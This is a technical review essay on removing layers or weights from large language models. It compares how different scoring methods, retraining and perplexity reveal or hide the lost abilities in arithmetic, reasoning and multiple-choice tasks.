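If multiple-choice scores hide damage because the options are given, the damage should show when the model has to write the answer itself. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* tests this by deleting one layer at a time from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scoring MMLU in three ways. Two use likelihoods, one of the answer options and the other of the tokens that continue the prompt. In the third, the model writes text until it reaches a final answer.

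Under both likelihood methods, scores dropped substantially only when the earliest layers were removed. When the model wrote its answers, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops. The questions and the deletions were the same, so whether a deep layer looked redundant depended only on the scoring method. The team concludes that likelihood scores greatly understate how fragile these models are.

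The contrast may not apply everywhere. Gromov and colleagues found that MMLU scores stayed level after they removed layers, even when the model wrote out its reasoning first. They used older models and often retrained them afterward, and either difference could have affected the result.

A written answer can also be marked wrong because its format breaks, even if the model has worked out the right answer. If the evaluation program looks for a letter after "The answer is" and the model writes "Downward force" instead, the model gets no point.

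The rule that a program uses to extract the final answer can have a very large effect on the score. Singh changed only this rule and rescored the same GSM8K answers from one unmodified model, and accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A drop of 33 points after layer removal could, in principle, come entirely from answers that the program can no longer read. The layer-removal study with three scoring methods reports no check for this, so its result shows that deep layers matter for producing a readable correct answer, but not whether they help make the answer correct, readable, or both.

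In *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, Song and Zheng (2026) removed many layers from two recent models. Many of the models' answers to competition mathematics problems ended normally but were wrong, so broken endings are not the whole explanation.

### The same questions in both forms

In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison between choosing an answer and writing one, but they used weight pruning, not layer removal. They set half of the weights in Qwen3-8B to zero with a method called WANDA, which picks weights that are small or whose inputs are usually weak. They tested the model on 200 reading-comprehension questions in each of nine languages.

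The analysis covered only the questions that the intact model got right both when it wrote the answer and when it chose from four options. After pruning, some of these became recognition-only, meaning that the model could still choose the right answer but no longer wrote it. This happened to 12% of the English questions, 34% of the Russian, 35% of the Arabic, 39% of the Swahili and 50% of the Bengali.

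Lucky guesses can account for only a few of the recognition-only questions. If the pruned model had lost the answers completely and guessed among four options, it would be wrong three times as often as it was right. Questions it failed in both forms would then outnumber the recognition-only ones by three to one, but it failed few questions in both forms.

The percentages overstate the net loss because the team kept only the questions that the intact model got right, which left out any that the pruned model newly got right. In English, accuracy on written answers fell by only 1.1 points, which suggests that gains on other questions offset many of the losses. So scores for written answers, like multiple-choice scores, can hide changes in which questions a model gets right.

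To find out what had happened to the lost answers, the team ranked the first token of the correct answer among all 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary. Its median rank was 3.5 on recognition-only questions and 17 on questions that the intact model had already failed. The team describes the lost answers as "demoted, not erased". Tests like these usually generate text by taking the top token every time, so a fall from first to third place is enough to lose the answer.

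Results from repeated sampling support this. Pruning lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model always took the top token. But when it sampled ten answers per question, at least one was right for 57.0% of questions before pruning and 56.3% after.

However, "erased" may be the wrong alternative to test here, because the model had a passage to answer from. These results mostly measure how well it finds and states an answer in a text, and they can't show whether facts stored in the weights survived.

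The team's own example also partly supports the objection about format. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century". The program marked the second answer wrong, although it is true, just less precise.

Several checks bear on how much of the gap comes from format and style:

- **Lenient marking.** The program accepted any answer that contained the reference wording, so extra words cost nothing. Two other ways of marking gave results in the same direction.
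- **Lists without the answer.** If a list of options helped only by showing what an answer should look like, a list of wrong options should help too. It didn't. Accuracy was 46.9% with no list, 42.2% with three wrong options, 32.1% with four unrelated ones and 75.8% when the list included the right answer. But 46.9% is also the intact model's score, so the team apparently ran this check before pruning. Wrong options may also mislead the model, which would hide any benefit from seeing the format.
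- **Harder wrong options.** When the team chose wrong options that looked as similar as possible to the right one, the overall share of recognition-only questions barely moved, from 27.2% to 26.5%.
- **One worked example.** Adding a single example to the prompt shrank the gap between the intact and pruned models from 23.5 to 5.5 points in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. In Bengali, it shrank only from 10.0 to 7.5.

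The last result is the best evidence for the objection. One example can't teach a model Swahili, but it can show how long and precise an answer should be. Wen and colleagues accept that this may be partly why the example helped.

For a rough comparison of three formats, the team divided each drop in accuracy by the amount that the model could have lost. Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.8%, a loss of 3.2 of the 65 points above chance, or 0.05. The average drop on this scale was 0.10 when the model saw the options but had to write its answer, and 0.21 when it wrote an answer without seeing them.

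So having to write the answer added about 0.05 to the gap, and having no list to pick from added another 0.11. The larger part of the gap therefore appears only when the model is no longer shown the right answer among the options. Some of that part may still come from style, since a list also shows the exact wording that the program accepts.

The gap also appeared in other models. With the same pruning, 39% of questions became recognition-only in Mistral-7B and 50% in Phi-3-mini. In the smaller Qwen3 models, though, multiple-choice accuracy fell at least as much as accuracy on written answers, so the multiple-choice score reflected the damage.

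The effect of the scoring method also applies to layer removal. Likelihood scoring compares the same few options however the model was damaged, so in either case it can miss that the model now ranks unlisted answers above the correct one. The sizes of the effects may differ, because layer removal also gives later layers inputs from the wrong depth.

The finding that answers are demoted rather than erased may not carry over either, at least for large cuts. Song and Zheng removed half the layers from two models without retraining, and gave them hundreds or thousands of tries at each mathematics and coding problem. On average, the models solved only 9.4% and 5.4% as many problems as the originals with the same number of tries. Those problems need much longer answers than the ones about the Azores, and removing half the layers is a severe cut, so a model that loses fewer layers could still produce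 many of the answers if given enough tries.

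## Which abilities fail without the removed layers, and does retraining restore them?

Men and colleagues' experiments left open whether models with layers removed fail at written mathematics because small errors build up as they write, or because the missing layers do work that every step needs. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these explanations by giving models arithmetic problems with single-token answers. They also retrained the cut models in several ways to see which abilities came back.

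### Retraining on the original model's own answers

The team removed about a quarter of the layers from each of four models that already followed instructions. They took prompts from a public dataset and replaced the accompanying answers with ones from the intact model. They then trained the cut model on these new answers, so that it had to match the original model's behaviour without also adapting to someone else's style. The main setting used about 90,000 prompts and ran on one graphics processor with QLoRA, the memory-saving method that Gromov and colleagues used for healing.

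These answers made much better training material than the dataset's own. For Llama-3.1-8B, they roughly doubled the average retention on written tasks, from 32.2% to 63.4%. Retention is the cut model's score as a percentage of the intact model's. Here it is for all four models, with the layers chosen by Block Influence:

| Model | Seven multiple-choice tests | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSum | Average of the four written tasks |
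|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 76% | 63% | 39% | 75% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 86% | 26% | 39% | 30% | 88% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81% | 33% | 28% | 40% | 86% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 82% | 40% | 51% | 72% | 7% | 42% |

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ ask for short Python programs and run them to see whether they work. The multiple-choice tests use likelihood scoring.

Counting only the points above chance, Llama kept about 84% of its multiple-choice performance, rather than 90%. That is still well above the 63% it kept on the written tasks.

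The team's description of summarisation as fairly robust to layer removal fits the XSum results for three of the models, but Mistral kept no more than 11% of its score under any combination of layer choice and training data they tried. After retraining, Llama kept 98% of its XSum score when the team had removed two layers chosen by Block Influence, but 4% when they had removed the last two layers. A better choice of layers can also reduce the drop on HellaSwag, so a loss after one particular cut may be due to which layers were removed, not just how many.

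Removing fewer layers did much less harm. After two well-chosen layers were removed, Llama kept 86% of its performance on the written tasks and ran about 1.1 times as fast.

### One layer at a time

To find out what goes wrong, the team also removed single layers from Llama, Qwen and Mistral, without retraining. Removing some layers made little difference, including early ones in Qwen and some of the deeper ones in Llama. Removing others sharply reduced performance in mathematics and programming but barely changed the quality of summaries. The location of these sensitive layers varied between models.

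A few particular layers probably contribute something that mathematics and programming need and summarising mostly doesn't, because removing them makes mathematics collapse while summaries survive. Every deletion creates a mismatch between the layers on either side of the gap, but a mismatch that harmed all tasks equally could not explain this difference on its own.

The team measured how often outputs repeated the same four-token sequences and found that repetition matched accuracy poorly, though it is a common explanation for bad written answers from models with layers removed. Near the sharp accuracy drops in Qwen and Llama, the text remained largely fluent. When they removed layer 24 of Mistral, repetition rose sharply but the scores held, because the model gave a valid answer before it started repeating itself.

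The mistakes were often elementary. In one problem, Gary starts with 4 chickens and now has 8 times as many, each laying 6 eggs a day, and the task is to find how many eggs he collects each week. A cut model correctly worked out that he has 32 chickens, but then calculated 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192, and 364 × 7 as 2,448 instead of 2,548.

### Arithmetic in a single token

Small errors can do a great deal of damage over a long solution. Suppose a solution takes 500 steps and one wrong step ruins it. If each step is right with probability 0.999, the whole solution is right with probability 0.999^500, or about 61%. If layer removal lowers that reliability to 0.995, the figure becomes 0.995^500, or about 8%. A test that asked for only one step would show a drop of 0.4 points, which is about the standard error of an MMLU score. (The example assumes that steps fail independently and that the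 model never catches its own mistakes. A model that checks its work would do better in both cases.)

So compounding could, in principle, turn a loss too small to notice into a collapse. If compounding were the whole explanation, a model with layers removed should do nearly as well as the original on problems that take one token to answer.

Shrestha and colleagues tested arithmetic with 200 problems such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", all with single-digit answers. The model got a point if it gave the correct digit the highest probability, so it didn't have to write anything. They also had Qwen write out its answers to the same kind of problem. For a comparable programming test, they made 200 Python expressions, each missing a final round, square or curly closing bracket, and asked the model to supply it.

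| Qwen2.5-7B | Arithmetic, one token | Arithmetic, written answer | Missing bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 96% | 80% | 85% |
| Seven of 28 layers removed | 37% | 22% | 40% |
| Removed, then retrained | 74% | 59% | 49.5% |

The fall from 96% to 37% can't come from errors that build up during writing, because the model answered with a single token. Part of it may come from the mismatch between the layers on either side of the gap, which retraining is meant to repair. But after retraining, the model still scored 22 points below the original on one-token answers and 21 points below it on written answers. Having to write out the answers made the problems harder for every version of the model, but it didn't increase the loss that remained after retraining.

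Across Qwen, Llama and Mistral, average accuracy on one-token arithmetic was 72.5% before layer removal, 29% after it and 51.1% after retraining. The bracket results are worse. The 40% accuracy is close to the roughly one third a model would get by guessing among three kinds of bracket, and retraining added fewer than ten points.

A loss of this size matters even in short solutions. If a problem needs four calculations, a model that gets each one right 96% of the time will get all four right 85% of the time. At 74% per calculation, it will get all four right only 30% of the time.

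It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that the cut model fails at GSM8K mainly because it can't calculate. The team had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, sort 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the intact Qwen and 100 from the cut and retrained one:

| What went wrong | Intact | Cut and retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 67 | 66 |
| Calculation only | 14 | 23 |
| Both | 1 | 5 |
| Format, or answer not extracted | 18 | 6 |

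Most of the added failures were errors of reasoning. The team stresses the rise in calculation errors, but it reports them as a share of wrong answers, and the cut model missed about 71% of the questions instead of 11%. As a share of all questions, failures of reasoning alone rose from about 7% to 47%, while failures that involved a calculation error rose from about 2% to 20%. This fits how Gromov and colleagues interpreted their own GSM8K result, that deep layers matter for reasoning.

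The last row shows that only 6 of the cut model's 100 failures came from a badly formatted or unextracted answer. Formatting explains few of the failures here, though it was a concern in the study that scored MMLU in three ways.

### Long solutions, loops and failing to stop

GSM8K solutions take a handful of steps, but newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, which gives errors far more room to compound. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested the 36-layer Qwen3-8B on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, removing layers in the order given by Block Influence. Accuracy declined gradually on MMLU, but on AIME24 it collapsed after they removed a single layer and was near zero by the time they had removed a tenth of the layers.

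The paper's more detailed experiments qualify this headline result. They gave the model between 512 and 8,192 tokens to think and compared three ways of reducing its number of layers: removing layers by Block Influence, removing them backwards from the second-to-last, and merging neighbouring layers. Averaged over the three methods, Qwen3-8B with one layer fewer solved 35.2% of the AIME24 problems at the smallest budget and 44.8% at the largest, so it kept much of its ability and still gained from longer thinking. With two layers fewer, it rose only from 7.8% to 14.8%. The general collapse therefore came when a second layer was removed, while the collapse after removing one layer depended on the removal method and test set-up. Each AIME24 problem is worth 3.3 points, so small differences in score are weak evidence.

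Many of the failed solutions were repetitive. Wang and colleagues counted an output as a loop if it contained the same run of 30 tokens at least ten times. The intact Qwen3-8B looped in 10% of its outputs. With one layer chosen by Block Influence removed, it looped in 40%, and with two removed, it looped in all of them. Penalizing repetition more strongly during sampling lowered accuracy, which fell from 47.8% to 12.2% at the strongest setting for the models with one layer removed.

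Retraining on worked solutions almost eliminated the loops, but accuracy generally stayed below the original model's. For example, after losing one layer, the smaller reasoning model s1.1-7B wrote repeatedly that 17 divides 83521 − 17. After retraining, it reached an answer without looping, but the answer was wrong, partly because it calculated the remainder of 5^4, or 625, divided by 11 as 10 instead of 9.

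A model that loops may already have found the answer. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, investigated this in October 2026 using weight pruning, which keeps every layer. They took competition-style problems that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had solved when intact, and set either 50% or 60% of the weights in its layers to zero:

| Result on problems the intact model solved | 50% of weights removed | 60% removed |
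|---|---|---|
| Still correct | 91.7% | 77.8% |
| Finished with a wrong answer | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| Never finished | 3.8% | 16.8% |

Nearly all the extra failures came from solutions that never ended. At 60%, about 41% of the unfinished solutions on this test already contained the correct answer, typically only 13% of the way through the text. Raising the length limit barely helped, because the models kept repeating themselves. When the team gave a pruned model the intact model's solution up to the point where the intact model stopped, the pruned model also assigned a very high probability to stopping there, but it often didn't reach a good stopping point in its own solutions.

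This suggests that some of the apparent loss of reasoning is a failure to commit to an answer, though how much is less clear. Nguyen and colleagues tried to correct the problem by adding a vector to the residual stream that pushed the model towards finishing. For a 14-billion-parameter model with 60% of its weights removed, this raised average accuracy on mathematics and programming from 44.0% to 47.1%, compared with 71.9% for the intact model. They accept that heavier pruning destroys real ability and that only changing the weights can restore it.

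Preventing loops probably recovers even less of the ability lost to layer removal. When Wang's team eliminated the loops, the models still gave wrong answers. The arithmetic test requires only a one-token answer, so a failure to stop can't affect the result.

### How much more training brings back

The 63.4% figure for Llama came from a small training budget, so Shrestha and colleagues tried an approach that should have favoured recovery on GSM8K. They had the intact models write eight solutions to each of the roughly 7,500 GSM8K training problems. They then trained all the weights of the cut models on these solutions, instead of a small set of added matrices. Llama rose from 0.9% straight after removal to 51.5% at its best, and Qwen rose from 2.1% to 65.2%. Neither got back to its original score:

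| GSM8K accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 79.3% | 89.4% | 46.1% |
| Cut, then trained on GSM8K problems (best score reached) | 51.5% | 65.2% | 11.3% |
| Cut, then trained on general prompts | 60.1% | 51.9% | 18.2% |

(For Qwen, both rows use layers that the team chose one at a time by their effect on test scores. The other columns use similarity scores.)

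The 51.5% and 11.3% are results of one training method, not upper limits. The team treats the GSM8K training as a test of recovery under favourable conditions, but their own results make those conditions look less favourable. Llama and Mistral did better after training on general prompts, perhaps because that training covered about twelve times as many different prompts. Only 42.6% of the GSM8K solutions Mistral learned from were correct, compared with 86.0% for Llama and 94.3% for Qwen, so bad examples can't explain much of the shortfall in Llama and Qwen. A Mistral model with layers removed later reached 28.5% through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

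More data also helped on GSM8K. The team retrained a version of Qwen pruned by Block Influence on a million of the original model's answers, about ten times the usual amount, and its score rose from 29.4% to 47.9%. But its MBPP+ and XSum scores fell, so its average retention over the written tasks barely changed, from 46.8% to 48.0%. At this scale, retraining seemed to shift ability between tasks as much as restore it.

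A far larger attempt is Minitron, a family of compressed models from Nvidia. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) removed 16 consecutive layers from the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. They then trained the remaining model on 94 billion tokens to match the original's next-token probabilities, a procedure called distillation. For comparison, they made a second model of the same size by narrowing all 32 layers instead, and trained it on the same number of tokens.

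| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | GSM8K after instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, intact | 65.3% | 48.6% | 83.8% |
| Narrower, 32 layers | 60.5% | 41.2% | 79.8% |
| Shorter, 16 layers | 58.7% | 16.8% | 71.1% |

The two compressed models have the same size and training budget, but one has fewer layers and the other has narrower layers. Their MMLU scores are less than two points apart. On GSM8K after distillation, however, the model with fewer layers scores less than half as much as the narrower one. This is good evidence that written mathematics depends on depth in a way that MMLU doesn't.

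Shrestha and colleagues trained the released 16-layer model further on self-generated answers, and it scored 23.9% on GSM8K. On one-token arithmetic, such as (7 + 5) − 6, it scored 13%, compared with 58% for the original model. Nearly 100 billion tokens of training had not restored this ability, and the extra training did not restore it either.

They are right to treat this as only suggestive, because it comes from a single model that differs from their own experiments in the share of layers removed, how those layers were chosen and the training data. The released version also comes from early in the process. For the table's last column, Nvidia's team trained the compressed models further on mathematics, code and instructions, and then on preferences between answers. This raised the 16-layer model's GSM8K score to 71.1%. Training on general text had not restored its mathematical ability,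 but targeted training supplied much of it. Sixteen layers are evidently enough to solve most GSM8K problems, although nobody has reported the later version's score on one-token arithmetic.

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report the most optimistic result in *Gradually Compacting Large Language Models for Reasoning Like a Boiling Frog*. They removed a small part of the model, retrained it on worked mathematics problems, and repeated the cycle until the model had lost around 40% of its parameters. Gemma-2-9B scored 70.0% on GSM8K at the start and 70.6% at the end. When they made the whole cut at once and retrained on the same data, it scored 58.7%. Smaller steps consistently gave better final scores.

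The experiment provides only limited evidence about layers, because much of the cut came from inside the MLPs. In Llama-3-8B, the team removed only the last two layers, along with 7,000 MLP neurons from each of the others. The comparison also favors the compressed models, because the originals did not get the extra mathematics training. Gemma's score rose to 77.6% in the early cycles, when little had been removed. An intact Gemma with the same training would probably have finished well above 70%, so the compressed model had lost some ability that its final score doesn't show.

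### What a recovered score shows about the missing layers

Even if retraining had fully restored every score, that would show only that the remaining layers can learn to do the removed layers' work, not that the removed layers did nothing in the original model.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, ran an experiment that shows how much retraining alone can supply. They trained a model with the design of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, removed 16 of its 32 layers, and retrained it on another 50 billion. It then averaged 64.4% on eight multiple-choice tests. They also trained 16-layer models from random weights, which had inherited nothing:

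| 16-layer model | Training after removal or from scratch | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cut from a 32-layer model | 50 billion tokens | 64.4% |
| Random starting weights | The same 50 billion | 60.7% |
| Random starting weights | All 250 billion | 66.2% |

A model with no inherited layers came within four points of the cut model after training on the same 50 billion tokens. With the full 250 billion, it did better. After this much retraining, a good final score is mostly evidence about the training data and the 16-layer design, and provides very little evidence about what the 16 missing layers did in the original model.

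The less a pruned model is retrained, the more its scores reflect the original model. Gromov and colleagues healed their models on at least 150 times fewer tokens than Xu and colleagues used, so the MMLU plateau Gromov's group found is much better evidence about the original model than a Minitron score is. Scores from before healing are still the best evidence.

How well retraining restores an ability depends on the model's starting point, so a failure to recover after thousands of examples doesn't prove that the ability was in the removed layers and is gone for good. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ReCal*, made two compressed versions of Qwen3-8B that were the same size but had lost different parts of the MLPs. On three years of AIME problems, the first scored 2.2% right after the cut and the second 25.7%. After identical retraining, they reached 41.7% and 48.5%, against 61.4% for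 the intact model, so the choice of what to cut still mattered after retraining. Both versions had kept all their layers, which shows that incomplete recovery isn't specific to layer removal.

Whether retraining restores an ability can also depend on the training settings. When Wang and colleagues removed two late layers from Qwen3-8B and trained it lightly on 1,000 examples, it scored 26.7% on AIME24 at one learning rate and 56.7% at the next one they tried. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so these scores represent 8 and 17 correct answers, and some of the difference is surely luck. Still, the result makes it hard to claim firmly that the damage is permanent.

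Shrestha and colleagues say their experiments do not establish that recovery is impossible, and Wang's team leaves open that large-scale retraining could succeed. The experiments do establish that the removed blocks as a whole were in use, because removing eight layers cut Llama's GSM8K accuracy from 79.3% to 0.9% before any retraining. Some of those eight layers may still have been idle, since the experiment removed them all together.

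## When do perplexity and task scores disagree about a layer?

Which layers look removable depends on how the experimenters rank them. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, took eight of the 32 layers out of Llama-3.1-8B in several ways. When they picked layers by Block Influence, the similarity score from *ShortGPT*, perplexity nearly tripled but MMLU barely moved. When they picked layers to keep perplexity low, perplexity rose much less, but MMLU fell almost to chance:

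| Rule for choosing the eight layers | Perplexity | MMLU | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Intact model) | 13.7 | 68.4% | 73.2% | 71.0% | 82.5% |
| Block Influence | 39.4 | 67.1% | 71.1% | 56.5% | 70.4% |
| Lowest perplexity | 22.6 | 27.0% | 54.4% | 57.7% | 73.5% |
| Best answers on five tests | 34.6 | 48.4% | 67.6% | 56.1% | 73.1% |

In WinoGrande, a model chooses which of two things a sentence refers to, and in PIQA it chooses which of two ways of doing an everyday task would work, so guessing scores 50% on both. The team measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles. They gave every cut model the same kind of repair, a matrix fitted without further training to approximate what the missing layers did, so the models differ only in which layers they lack.

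According to the team, the model needs certain middle layers for MMLU, but removing them hardly affects its perplexity on Wikipedia text. A search for low perplexity removes those layers, while Block Influence removes deeper ones. When the team searched for good MMLU answers instead, the search removed deep layers, as Block Influence does, and the model scored 67.6%. An experimenter would therefore call the middle layers redundant if they used perplexity, but the deep layers redundant if they used MMLU.

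The versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B that the team pruned for low perplexity scored about 25% on MMLU because they chose wrong letters, not because they stopped answering with a letter. They still put 80% to 93% of their probability on the four letters, and none chose the same letter for more than 56% of the questions.

The pruned models may have lost the link between an answer and its letter rather than the knowledge itself. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions usually scored without letters, the low-perplexity version of Llama scored 59.9% and the Block Influence version 59.3%. But WinoGrande doesn't use letters either, and the low-perplexity version fell nearly to chance there, so losing that link can't be the whole explanation.

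The pattern also varies between models. Removing 16 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.8-27B left it with an MMLU score of 52.4% when the layers were chosen to keep perplexity low, and 24.1% when they were chosen by similarity. Even with the low-perplexity choice, the model lost about half of its original 58.5 points above chance, while its perplexity rose by only about 30%, from 10.1 to 13.3.

Perplexity and task scores mostly agreed on easier tests. The team tried every way of removing up to six pairs of neighbouring layers from three models, and up to four pairs from a fourth. In 10 of 14 cases, the removal that gave the lowest perplexity also gave the highest accuracy on five commonsense and science tests, or came within one standard error of the highest. In the other four, a different removal gave accuracy 2 to 7 points higher.

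### Every token against a few

Perplexity counts every token in a text equally, while a task score usually depends on a few tokens and on whether the correct one is more probable than the alternatives.

Take a text of 1,000 tokens in which ten tokens state the facts that a test asks about. Suppose the model gives each of the ten a probability of 0.5, more than any alternative. Layer removal could then do either of these things:

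| Change after removal | Perplexity | Facts the model still gets right |
|---|---|---|
| The ten tokens fall from 0.5 to 0.05, behind a wrong alternative | Up 2% | 0 of 10 |
| The other 990 tokens become half as probable | Nearly doubles | 10 of 10 |

In the first case, the loss on each of the ten tokens rises by 2.3, but this raises the average over 1,000 tokens by only 0.023. In the second, the damage affects everything except what the test measures.

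There is some evidence that real text is this uneven. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes work by Fang and colleagues in which 9% of tokens counted as "key". Perplexity on those tokens correlated with task performance at about −0.96, while perplexity on the other 91% had almost no correlation with it. Fang's team was not studying layer removal, but the same averaging applies to any change in a model.

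The measured change in perplexity also depends on the choice of text. Wikipedia articles almost never contain multiple-choice questions, so if a layer mainly helped the model choose among lettered answers, deleting it would hardly change perplexity on those articles, however carefully one weighted the tokens.

### Redundant for which objective?

Some researchers conclude that redundancy isn't a property of a layer at all. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, define it relative to three things: the model, an objective (the quantity to keep low) and the data on which to measure it. For a cut of M layers, they look for this set:

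S* = the M layers whose removal gives the lowest loss on the chosen objective and data

A layer counts as redundant if it belongs to S*. This definition makes the dependence explicit, but it's a weak sense of "redundant", because there is always some set of M layers whose removal does the least harm, even if removing them ruins the model.

The team tested Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, removing seven or nine layers without retraining. Their two objectives were perplexity on C4 (a collection of web text) and a "task likelihood margin" on commonsense questions, which favours models that separate right answers from wrong ones. For each objective they ran seven search algorithms, from a simple ranking of single layers to an evolutionary search.

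Searches that optimized for low perplexity mostly removed a run of neighbouring layers in the middle-to-late part of the model, while those that optimized the task objective removed layers that were more spread out.

The size of this difference is hard to judge because the team shows it in a diagram and reports overlap figures only for searches that used the same objective. Overlap is the number of layers that both searches removed, divided by the number that at least one removed. Under perplexity, it averaged 0.63 for the Llama models and 0.36 for Qwen. For sets of seven layers, that is an average of between five and six shared layers in Llama and fewer than four in Qwen. Two of the Qwen searches had no layer in common, although both minimised perplexity on the same text. Some of the difference between objectives could therefore be ordinary variation between searches, at least in Qwen.

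The effect on perplexity was enormous, and the effect on task scores was small. Here is Qwen3-8B with seven of its 36 layers removed by a step-by-step search:

| Objective | WikiText perplexity | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | PIQA | BoolQ | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Intact model) | 9.7 | 74.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% | 86.6% | 74.1% |
| Perplexity | 15.6 | 59.1% | 64.8% | 72.6% | 69.5% | 61.1% |
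| Task | 541 | 52.9% | 59.8% | 66.1% | 86.4% | 61.0% |

One of the two models with layers removed has about 35 times the perplexity of the other, but their average task scores are almost the same. On BoolQ, the model with a perplexity of 541 matched the original model's score.

But BoolQ is a poor test for this purpose. Su and colleagues leave it out of their averages because layer removal changes how readily a model answers yes or no, which can move the BoolQ score by 20 points or more regardless of the scores on other tests. In the table, the model cut for the task objective did worse on the other three tests shown, so the averages are equal only because of BoolQ.

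The same pattern holds across the whole study. When the published scores are averaged over all three models, both cuts and all seven searches, the task objective is 1.0 point ahead on the six tests. It is 10.6 points ahead on BoolQ but averages 0.9 points behind on the other five. Choosing layers with commonsense questions therefore gave no overall advantage on commonsense tests other than BoolQ, where a shift towards "yes" or "no" can distort the score. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of search changed accuracy about as much as the choice of objective.

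They also compared how the seven cut models ranked by perplexity and by accuracy. Among models cut for the task objective, lower perplexity went with higher accuracy in all six comparisons, with a median rank correlation of 0.55. Among models cut for perplexity, the relationship was weak and usually reversed, with a median of −0.27. The spread of perplexities could explain this more simply than the team's interpretation, which is that the two measures are misaligned. Models cut for the task objective differed in average perplexity by a factor of at least six, while those cut for perplexity were often nearly tied, ranging only from 19.6 to 21.0 for Llama-3.1-8B with seven layers removed. Perplexity seems to predict accuracy only when the gaps between models are large. Each correlation also rests on only seven models, some of them identical.

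A bigger weakness is that the team changed the objective and the data together, so either could have caused the differences. When Chen and colleagues ranked the layers of Llama-2-7B by perplexity, they chose different layers to remove depending on whether they used WikiText, C4 or SlimPajama, another collection of training text, but ranking by cosine similarity gave the same layers each time. So the data can change the choice even when the objective stays the same, which supports the suggestion in an earlier abstract of Kim's study, *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models*, that "a universal layer ranking may not exist". The cosine similarity result is only weak evidence against this, since that score doesn't measure what the rest of the model does with a layer's output.

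### Why Nvidia stopped ranking layers by perplexity

Nvidia's engineers also encountered this disagreement between perplexity and task scores while building their Minitron models. In July 2024, *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* recommended using perplexity or Block Influence to decide which layers to cut. A month later, Sreenivas and colleagues switched to accuracy on WinoGrande.

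One experiment compared two ways of removing 16 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B. When the 16 layers whose individual removal raised the loss least were cut, the model scored 50% on WinoGrande, which is chance. When layers 16 to 31 were cut as a block, it scored 59.5%, even though scattered cuts could give a lower loss than any single block. The gap in WinoGrande scores persisted during retraining.

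This is useful evidence from people with a practical reason to get the answer right, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking measure. One cut removed scattered layers and the other removed a single contiguous block, so the layout may explain some of the gap. They also chose the block by its WinoGrande score and then tested it on WinoGrande. The comparison by Su's team is stronger because they used separate questions for choosing layers and for testing, and ran the same search with different objectives.

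Other teams found that perplexity and task scores disagree in the same direction. In Chen's experiments, the model with the lower perplexity did worse on tasks. *GPTailor* (2025), which searches for ways to cut and recombine layers, reports considerably worse results on most tasks when the search is guided by WikiText perplexity instead of MMLU accuracy.

Choosing which layers to remove by a task score tends to protect only that task. The versions that Su's team chose for MMLU had 1.7 to 4.9 times the perplexity of those chosen for low perplexity, and the Qwen3-14B versions also scored 3 to 10 points lower on the five other tests. *A Deeper Look at Depth Pruning of LLMs* describes a similar trade-off, in which a layer ranking that improves results on one task can worsen them on another.

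### An earlier warning from weight pruning

Researchers had doubts about perplexity before the well-known layer-removal papers appeared. Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) assembled LLM-KICK, a set of tests for compressed models, in *Compressing LLMs*. They set weights to zero in Vicuna, a family of chat models built on Meta's LLaMA, but kept every layer.

Perplexity did not change significantly until roughly 45% to 60% of the weights were removed. But on short factual questions, the pruned models stayed within 5% of the original's performance only until about 20% to 25% of the weights were removed, and then their performance fell steeply. MMLU scores began to fall in a similar range but less abruptly, which the team attributed to the model having to select an answer rather than produce one.

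The models did much better when the prompt included documents containing the answer. Vicuna-7B then stayed within the 5% limit until about 40% of its weights were removed, and Vicuna-13B until about 50%. They could still find facts in the prompt after they had begun to fail at recalling facts from memory. The quality of their news summaries also dropped little.

Perplexity and task scores disagree partly because the team judged them by different standards. They applied a 5% limit to task scores but judged perplexity by whether its curve looked flat. A small rise in that curve can hide a failure to predict a few important tokens.

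Later work supports the warning but narrows it. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports the same gap between selecting an answer and producing one in newer models. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) compressed Llama-3.1-8B in six ways, four with quantisation and two with weight pruning, and tested each version on financial tasks. Ranking the six versions by perplexity gave exactly the same order as ranking them by their scores on classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence about a company is positive.

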